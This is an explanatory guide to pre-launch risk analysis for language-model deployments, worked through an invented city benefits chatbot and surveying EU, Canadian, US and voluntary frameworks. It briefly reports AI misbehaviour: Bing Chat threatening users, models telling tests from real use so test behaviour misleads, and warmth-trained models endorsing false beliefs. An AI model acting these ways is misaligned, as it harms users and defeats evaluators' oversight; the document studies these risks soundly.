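# Risk analysis for deploying large language models before evidence is available

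## What a deployment risk analysis is, and why it is done before the evidence

A deployment risk analysis is a written account of how a language model could harm people when used in a particular setting, how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Organisations use it to decide whether to launch, in what form and with which precautions. They usually make that decision before anyone has observed real users with the system, so the analysis has to rely largely on estimates.

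### Language models and their deployment

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Developers train it on huge amounts of writing until it predicts the next word well, then train it further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model generates its answers from patterns learned in training, which doesn't guarantee that they are true, and it can produce a false statement in the same confident tone as a correct one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than a hundred experts, attributes part of this problem to training, because the aim of predicting the next word only partly overlaps with the aim of giving people accurate, helpful information.

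Deployment means putting a language model to use in a particular setting, with its instructions, data, tools, users and human oversight. The same model can draft advertisements for one company and answer questions about insulin for another, with very different dangers. A risk analysis therefore needs to cover the whole arrangement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise assesses catastrophic misuse risks for the system, including its tools, interfaces and surrounding software, rather than for the model alone.

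Two organisations usually share the work. The provider develops and supplies the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own service or work. One organisation can be both. The European Commission's *Article 3* page shows that, under the EU's AI Act, "provider" also covers an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts that system into service under its own name.

The benefits assistant, an invented example, is a chatbot that a city puts on its website to answer residents' questions about welfare benefits. A technology company provides the underlying system. The city, as deployer, writes the chatbot's instructions, loads the benefit rules and decides whether a caseworker reviews any of the answers.

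### Hazard, harm and risk

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model that states false rules with confidence. Harm is the damage to people, groups, institutions or the environment when a hazard takes effect. For example, a resident believes the false rule, never applies, and falls behind on the rent. Exposure is how many people encounter the hazard and how often. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad the harm is. Risk is a harm considered together with its likelihood and severity, which is close to the AI Act's wording.

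In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use an ocean crossing to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries little. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards to show that more safeguards shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. They counted simple awareness as a safeguard, which is a modest argument for writing a risk analysis at all. In their example, a driver who knows about the hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

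Their more lasting contribution was to break "what is the risk?" into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability *times* consequence. They preferred probability *and* consequence, which keeps the two separate. Two scenarios for the benefits assistant show why. All the figures are invented, and assume that 10,000 residents each use the assistant once a month.

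| What goes wrong (invented) | How likely | Consequence | Likelihood × consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates an income limit and an eligible resident does not apply | 1 in 1,000 conversations, or about 10 residents a month | $600 lost per resident | $6,000 a month |
| A faulty update gives every user the wrong renewal deadline | 1 in 1,000 in any month | 10,000 residents lose $600 each, $6 million in all | $6,000 a month |

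Multiplying out each row gives the same result, but no city would treat the two the same way. It could repay ten households a month without much trouble, while a $6 million error affecting 10,000 households at once would be an emergency.

Any such list is incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that the scenarios to fear are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row called "other" and estimating its probability from the available experience. This stops the analyst from treating the missing scenarios as impossible, though it does not reveal what they are. Kaplan later advised starting with a clear description of what happens when everything goes as planned, since failures are departures from that sequence. For the benefits assistant, the planned sequence is that a resident asks a question, gets the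 right rule, applies and receives the money.

The "1 in 1,000" in the table is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, which means it expresses a state of knowledge. They distinguished probability from frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials and can in principle be counted. A city that has not launched its assistant has no trials to count. Some critics doubt that such a number means much without data to support it.

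### What is missing before launch

A pending input is a quantity or fact that the analysis needs and that nobody has yet measured or supplied. A provisional value, meaning a stated estimate or range, stands in for it until the result arrives. Before a launch the following are usually pending all at once:

- The error rate on the real task. A provider may publish scores on general tests. The share of wrong answers about one city's housing supplement, asked in residents' own words, stays unknown until someone collects such questions and checks the replies.
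- How users behave. They may leave out the fact that decides their case, or act on an answer without checking it.
- Who will use the system. A city may plan for claimants and also get landlords, teenagers asking on behalf of their parents, and people in the middle of an eviction.
- Whether the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that protections can fail when someone writes in a language that was rare in the training data. A benefits office in a city with many migrants should worry about that.
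- Incident records. A system that has never run has none, and the records of similar systems are thin. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remains limited for most risks.

The best evidence against filling these gaps with the provider's test results comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be involved and to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a control group, who used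 whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

Given the full scenario, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

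Information was lost during the conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

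Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these problems. They scored the models on exam questions matched to the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while real users working with it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

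Much stronger models have since replaced the three in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). A newer model may well ask better questions and lose less accuracy when people use it, so the 60-point gap is not a reliable estimate for a launch today. The finding about method is more likely to still hold. Tests of the model alone did not show how large the gap was, and a deployer who has only such tests today could not tell whether it had closed.

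Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A deployer who has a model retrained for a friendlier tone can therefore change its behaviour without the change appearing in standard scores. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A bad score is still an excellent reason not to launch, but most of the items listed above remain unresolved even after a good one.

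The analyst can make the guesswork explicit. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to systems with little or no failure history. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They argue that current safety assessments rest on unrecorded assumptions, so that when one fails the whole assessment may fail with it. Their method is one of several proposals, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus yet on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

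### The dispute over acting before evidence

People disagree about whether anyone should act on estimates like these. Their debate is mostly about laws for AI developers, but much of the reasoning also applies to smaller matters such as a city's chatbot.

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The International AI Safety Report describes both dangers but does not recommend a policy.

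Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, because the available evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study than those that are easy to measure. Finally, a record of success can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, nine successful launches helped engineers to discount the warnings.

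Their remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry, while process regulation limits how they go about it, as a nutrition label requirement does. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those rules produce the missing knowledge. Their list of 15 process measures includes internal risk assessments. They doubt that companies will write candid assessments unprompted, because lawyers warn engineers that a written note about a danger may later appear in court.

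The opposing camp wants decisions to be based on risks that AI has been shown to add. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. He said the discussion of those risks had so far consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, makes the more qualified argument that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill the same year, arguing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues quote all three and warn against treating the camp as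 a single bloc.

The two sides agree more than the quotations suggest. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, and the seventeen researchers ask for evaluation, incident reporting, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The two sides disagree about how much anyone should have to do, or forgo, while the evidence is still coming in.

The disagreement is milder for a single deployer. A risk analysis is a process requirement in Casper and colleagues' sense, so it forbids nothing and the city may still launch. Their claim that the burden is light relies on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind having already promised similar work. A benefits office with a handful of staff is a different case, and the depth of the analysis should match the stakes.

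It is also fair to ask how much risk a deployment adds, and an analysis can estimate this by subtracting a baseline, the harm that would occur without the deployment. Suppose the same 10,000 residents of the invented city would otherwise ring a phone line, whose clerks wrongly discourage 4 of them a month from claiming. The assistant causes 10 lost claims a month, so it adds 6. If the clerks discouraged 15, the assistant would be safer than the phone line.

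Waiting therefore has its own risks. Kaplan and Garrick told critics of the reactor study that any alternative, including doing nothing, also needs a risk analysis, and that this analysis will be incomplete in the same way. Their reply slightly overstates the similarity, because the gaps are rarely the same size. A phone line has years of complaints on file, for example, while a new chatbot has none. But a city that postpones its assistant is still choosing to leave its residents with the phone line in the meantime.

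The analysis proceeds in this order:

1. Find out what laws and standards ask for before launch.
2. Describe the deployment and the people it affects, including those who never use it.
3. Choose the categories of harm to examine.
4. Trace the risk pathway for each harm, meaning the sequence of events that leads to it from a hazard.
5. Estimate likelihood without data from the deployment.
6. Rate severity and rank the risks.
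7. State the uncertainty about inputs that are still pending.
8. Decide on launch, and revise the analysis as results arrive.

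## What laws and standards ask for before launch

Most of the rules that call for a risk analysis before launch don't apply to a city with a chatbot. Some bind the few companies that train the largest models, and others bind national government departments. *Article 27* of the EU's AI Act fits the city best, but it does not apply until December 2027. A city can still borrow from all of these rules, because together they list most of what a good analysis contains. They offer much less guidance on how to carry out the analysis, and very little on what to write when the evidence doesn't exist yet.

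### Duties on the organisation that uses the system

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging whether people are eligible for public benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes how the system could affect rights such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

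The deployer must complete the assessment before first use. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has carried out.

A chatbot that only explains benefit rules may fall outside Annex III, while one that tells a resident "you do not qualify" comes much closer to judging eligibility. Suppose that the invented city is in the EU and concludes that its benefits assistant is covered. It could fill in all six required elements today:

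| Required element | The city's entry (all invented) | Pending input |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process and purpose the system serves | Answers questions about benefit rules; caseworkers decide every claim | Whether residents treat an answer as a decision |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | A 12-month trial, about 10,000 conversations a month | Actual traffic |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their families, landlords waiting for rent | Who really uses it |
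| (d) Specific risks of harm to those groups | 10 residents a month wrongly put off claiming, at $600 each | The error rate on real questions |
| (e) Human oversight | Caseworkers reread a random 500 conversations a month | How many errors they notice |
| (f) What happens if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager, a complaint form, a reply within 10 working days | Whether misinformed residents complain |

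The third column is not part of the law. The article sets no scale for likelihood and no minimum standard of evidence, and it does not require the deployer to mark which entries are guesses. The deployer must take account of the information the provider supplies about the system and update any element that changes or goes out of date during use. The duty to update covers later evidence, but it does not help with the decision the city has to make now.

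After completing the assessment, the deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the Act. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were behind schedule.

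The regulation also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the old wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" that document. The deployer may now refer to the document's relevant sections or copy them into the rights assessment, and the template must allow for this.

The template is still a draft. The European Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked deployers to try the draft on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). The draft is a set of questions that follows the article's structure. Deployers will have to use the final version, so its questions will probably shape their assessments more than the article does.

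In the meantime, several groups have offered methods of their own:

- ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* leads public authorities through five phases and includes a questionnaire.
- Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the duty's origins and sets out the main elements of a model template.
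- An expert note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, adds a method, though it is not official EU guidance. As Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reported, it rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Serious damage to one right therefore can't disappear behind good results on the others.
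- *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process. It builds on recital 96 of the Act, which suggests involving stakeholders but does not oblige anyone to.

Canada's rules leave far less to the analyst's judgment. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire with fixed points for each answer. It covers the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision, and the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

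A department can complete the questionnaire with little evidence because the questions cover things it already knows, such as whether a decision is reversible, and not the probability that the system will be wrong. Planned safeguards can also lower the score. Suppose the invented city used the questionnaire and its assistant scored 55% of the possible impact points, which is level III. If the city's answers about safeguards earned at least 80% of the points available for them, the formula would reduce the impact score by 15% and bring the assistant down to level II, even if nobody had tested whether the safeguards worked.

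US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the findings of an independent reviewer. An official must then accept the risk in writing. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place.

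Under the memorandum, an agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the system some other way, such as by sending it queries and studying the replies. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from the full set of practices. This gives an agency a lawful way to collect evidence, but people in the pilot may have less protection than those who come later. The agency chooses which test to use and how to express likelihood.

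Unlike the federal rules, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered private deployers. It required an impact assessment, repeated every year, from organisations using AI to help decide matters such as jobs, housing, health care and government services. It addressed discrimination, so an assistant that misled every resident equally would have passed. Legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the current statute is a safer guide for deployers in Colorado than the many summaries of the 2024 text.

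### Duties on model developers and large platforms

A city that rents a model cannot inspect how it was trained, but the company that built it can. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce their models' large-scale dangers. The category covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models.

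Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show how they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the code. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

Before placing a model on the market, signatories must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. All signatories must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also look for others, including threats to public health and fundamental rights.

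To analyse each risk, the signatory starts from written scenarios, gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, tests the model, works out how the harm would arise, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring after release. The "model-independent" evidence is the most useful idea in the chapter for a deployer with no test results. Samwald and colleagues list literature reviews, incident databases, studies of comparable models and forecasts of general trends. A city could consult most of these for its own setting.

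The Code often requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. It does not name the risk-modelling methods that qualify. Since Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in this field, each company largely has to decide for itself which methods meet the standard. Signatories may also report the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a numerical range.

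This freedom makes regulators' work harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more positive and judges that the chapter goes far beyond the industry practice of its time. The two assessments are compatible, because companies now have to analyse more than they did, even though the AI Office can't easily compare the results.

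The Code is more explicit about missing evidence than the other EU instruments. It invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete risk assessment. In those cases, signatories should consider where adoption and research are heading. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They can give the estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, but they must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide view.

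The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A small deployer won't have a department for each, but it can at least have someone besides a risk's owner check that risk.

The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* (unofficial full text, Zacherl, 2025) has a more immediate use. It lets a company that builds its system on someone else's model ask for additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days. The invented city's supplier could use this to replace some provisional values, perhaps on how well the model handles a particular language, but it would not learn the model's error rate on the city's own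 benefit rules.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also concentrates on the largest developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fuller duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use those assessments in deciding whether to deploy. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it does not cover harms such as a resident losing $600 in benefits. Developers choose their own thresholds and methods.

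The EU's Digital Services Act can apply to a chatbot if the website that hosts it is an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment covers illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors. It must consider the probability and severity of the risks, but the Act gives no scale for either and no procedure for assessing a function without a track record.

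The platform is also the first to judge whether a new function is "critical", and it has an interest in the answer. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers whether X made the required assessment before deploying Grok's functions. The European Union's 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act assessment the first step for AI built into one of these very large services, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

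### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

An organisation outside all these laws can start with the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is free and voluntary, and it divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map comes closest to a risk analysis before launch. The organisation describes the system's intended purpose, its setting, its expected users, the people it could affect and the organisation's own assumptions. It then records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

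Under the Map function, a likelihood estimate can draw on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, but there is no formula for turning these into a number. Under Measure, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure, which is close to a list of pending inputs. The benefits assistant's entry might read "error rate on housing questions, not measured, 1 in 1,000 assumed" (the figure is invented).

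NIST's 2024 generative AI profile applies the framework to systems such as chatbots and lists twelve risks, with suggested actions for each. The profile also warns that existing tests may not match the setting where people will use a system, and that a good result on a professional exam does not establish that the system is reliable in that profession. Bean and colleagues' medical experiment later illustrated this problem clearly. The framework's text may change, since the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it.

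ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and what to document, including the data, the deployment environment, the affected parties, foreseeable benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. Any organisation may use it, but cannot be certified against it, because it contains recommendations rather than requirements. It suits a city that needs a structure for its assessment file, though the city still has to choose its own scales and decide how to estimate likelihood.

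Drafters are writing a European standard on risk management for AI systems, prEN 18228, to support the AI Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), they finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. The standard's revised scope was still going through approval in February 2026. The draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people.

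### The complaint that the duties become paperwork

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. EU legislators partly agree, acknowledging in the amending regulation that delays in preparing standards and establishing regulators made compliance more burdensome than expected.

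Another objection, besides cost, is that an organisation can complete the form without making anyone safer. The invented city's table shows how. Its entry on human oversight is that caseworkers will reread 500 of the month's 10,000 conversations, chosen at random. Ten of the 10,000 cost a resident money, so the caseworkers would come across one of these about every two months on average, and might not recognise it. The complaint form won't help much either, because a resident who believes a false rule has no reason to complain.

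Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), defends the duty in a press release. She calls assessment "good practice and good for business", says it gives companies legal certainty, and welcomes simpler rules as long as they do not weaken rights. The release announces a report for which FRA interviewed providers and deployers of AI systems. Still, a rights agency's support is weak evidence that assessments change what organisations do.

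The city's entries on harm and oversight, read together, show that rereading a random sample of 500 conversations is the wrong check. Suppose the assistant tells the resident that they probably don't qualify in 400 of the 10,000 conversations (again, an invented figure). Rereading all 400 would take less time than rereading the random 500, and would include almost all of the harmful conversations. The city can see this only because it put numbers in both entries, which Article 27 does not require. An analyst who wants the assessment to do more than meet the legal requirement should therefore add the numbers anyway, and mark which of them are provisional.

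### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must act, and when | Harms and affected groups | Likelihood | Missing evidence | Force and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rights assessment | Public bodies, public-service companies, and credit and insurance deployers; before first use | Specific harms to each affected group | No scale | Update when facts change | Binding from 2 December 2027; template in draft |
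| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the largest models; before market | Four set risks, plus others found | Estimate required, method open | Precaution, trends, stated assumptions | Voluntary, July 2025; the duty behind it is binding |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines; yearly and before critical new functions | Illegal content, rights, elections, health, minors | Must be considered, no scale | No procedure | Binding |
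| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments; before production | Rights, health, economic interests, environment | Not asked; fixed scoring of impact | Uses facts known in advance | Binding on departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI; before use | Privacy, civil rights, safety | Method open | Other tests if code is closed; pilots | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
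| California SB 53 | Largest developers; by release of a new model | Catastrophic harm only | Developer sets thresholds | No procedure | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | Deployers in areas such as jobs and housing; yearly | Discrimination | No scale | No procedure | Postponed to 30 June 2026 for a rewrite |
| NIST framework and profile | Any organisation; Map precedes the go-ahead | People, organisations, society, environment | Recorded for each impact, method open | Document what can't be measured | Voluntary, 2023 and 2024 |
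| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation; it sets the timing | Individuals, groups, society | Method open | Left to the organisation | Voluntary, 2025 |

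## Describing the deployment and the people it affects

Every figure in a risk analysis refers to a particular system and particular people. An error rate means little until the analyst knows who receives the errors and what they do next. The analyst therefore starts by describing the deployment, then lists everyone it could harm. Neither task needs test results, so a city can begin while it is still choosing a supplier.

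### One model, many possible systems

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a language model system broadly enough to include its prompts, its tools and the people who operate it. A risk analysis can manage with six parts:

- **Model:** which one, which version, and who supplies it.
- **Instructions and context:** the standing orders that the deployer writes, plus whatever else the model sees when it answers, such as earlier messages.
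- **Data:** the documents the system looks things up in, and any extra material used to train it.
- **Tools:** the searches, databases and forms it can operate.
- **Delegated authority:** what it may do or decide without a person's approval.
- **Human oversight:** who checks its work, when, and with what power to correct it.

The risk of a deployment depends on both the model and its use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) compares two uses of a model that occasionally writes a false summary. Condensing a film review for personal use carries little risk, while condensing a legal contract may carry a lot. Suppose the same model leaves out something important in 1 of every 100 summaries in both uses (an invented rate). Among 100 film reviews, the error would lead to one disappointing evening, but among 100 tenancy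 contracts, it might leave one tenant unaware of a $2,000 penalty clause.

GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) offers in a phone app, shows how a deployment can change a language model's risks. It runs on the same model as the general chatbot Claude, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Claude will discuss almost anything, while GOV.UK Chat answers from official guidance and, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), does not attempt to give advice. These limits remove many of the ways a general chatbot can go wrong, but putting the chatbot in a government app adds a new problem, because people may take its answers as official.

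Delegated authority can change a deployment's risks even more. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* reports a plan for GOV.UK Chat to move from providing answers to performing actions. The caseworker tools that the company Nava is developing already range from explaining programme rules to filling in applications and checking documents. If a city lets its chatbot submit claims, it has created a new deployment and needs to describe it again, even if nothing else changes.

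Deployers can easily overrate human oversight. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about SNAP, the American food stamp programme. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone and averaged 49%. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy was deliberately set between 53% and 100%. The best suggestions (96% to 100% right) raised the average by 27 percentage points. However, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers were best at answering on their own. Putting a caseworker between the model and the resident does stop some errors, but how many it stops is a pending input to the risk analysis.

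No single person will know enough to fill in all six parts, so Piorkowski and colleagues split their questionnaire into three stages. The project owner describes the use, then data scientists answer questions about the model once someone has chosen it, and later about the finished system. "Not found in the documentation" is an acceptable answer to the questions about the model. For example, if nobody can find out whether the developer screened the training data for toxic content, Piorkowski and colleagues would keep toxic output on the list of potential risks. It is sensible to treat any blank in the description the same way.

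Here is the description of the benefits assistant. Every entry is invented.

| Part | The benefits assistant (invented) | Pending input |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial model that the provider hosts and updates | Whether an update will arrive during the trial |
| Instructions and context | Explain the rules plainly, link to the source page, refer anyone who wants a decision to a caseworker; the model also sees the resident's earlier messages | How often replies depart from the instructions |
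| Data | 240 pages of benefit rules, in English only | Who corrects the pages when an income limit changes |
| Tools | A search over those pages | Whether the search works for questions in other languages |
| Delegated authority | None; it cannot open, change or decide a claim | Whether residents treat an answer as a decision |
| Human oversight | Caseworkers reread every conversation in which the assistant suggests that the resident doesn't qualify, about 4,000 a year | How many errors they catch |

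### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and scale

A statement of intended use can be short. *ExploreGen*, by Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, describes each use in five fields taken from earlier work: the domain, the purpose, the capability that serves it, the "AI user" (the organisation in charge, or deployer) and the "AI subject". For the benefits assistant, the domain is welfare benefits, the purpose is explaining eligibility rules, the capability is answering questions in everyday language, the AI user is the city, and the AI subjects are residents. Writing such a statement takes ten minutes, but many developers skip it. *ExploreGen* cites a survey of about 32,000 model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, in which only 17% to 23% of the cards had completed sections on intended uses and on risks and limitations.

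Foreseeable misuse often comes from people who mean no harm and are using the nearest tool for the job they have. Under the blog post announcing GOV.UK Chat, a reader having trouble with a visa account asked for help and posted passport and application details in the public comments. People will do the same in a chat window, and GDS says its system warns users against sharing personal information and filters out what they share anyway. Residents of the invented city might try several income figures until one qualifies, or ask whether claiming a benefit could endanger a visa, a question the 240 pages don't cover.

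A language model can help extend such a list. Herdel and colleagues had GPT-4 list possible uses of facial recognition, and its list included 96% of the uses they had found in a literature review. It also included uses the literature had overlooked, and many of the listed uses were new to the 25 developers and compliance experts who took part in the evaluation. The test covered only one much-studied technology, so the 96% may not carry over to a benefits chatbot. Using a model to suggest entries for someone to check still costs the city almost nothing.

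The next details to describe are scale and duration. The example has so far assumed a round 10,000 conversations a month. The city's fuller plan is a 12-month trial with 100,000 conversations about eligibility, 15% of them in a language other than English (all invented). That is about 8,300 conversations a month, 1,250 of them not in English. The trial's length also matters because the city changes its income limits every January, so the rules will change once while people are relying on the assistant.

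An analyst should also specify whether they are counting conversations or answers. The GOV.UK team's evaluation of a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026), which suggests about 2.6 answers per conversation. At that rate the benefits assistant would give 260,000 answers a year, and its error rate per answer would look much better than its error rate per conversation.

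### The service it replaces or supplements

To estimate the baseline, the analyst has to know what residents do now. Usually they call a government office, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance on assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lists "zero questions" to settle before building or deploying anything, including whether existing technologies and processes would do the job better, given the marginal risk of introducing AI.

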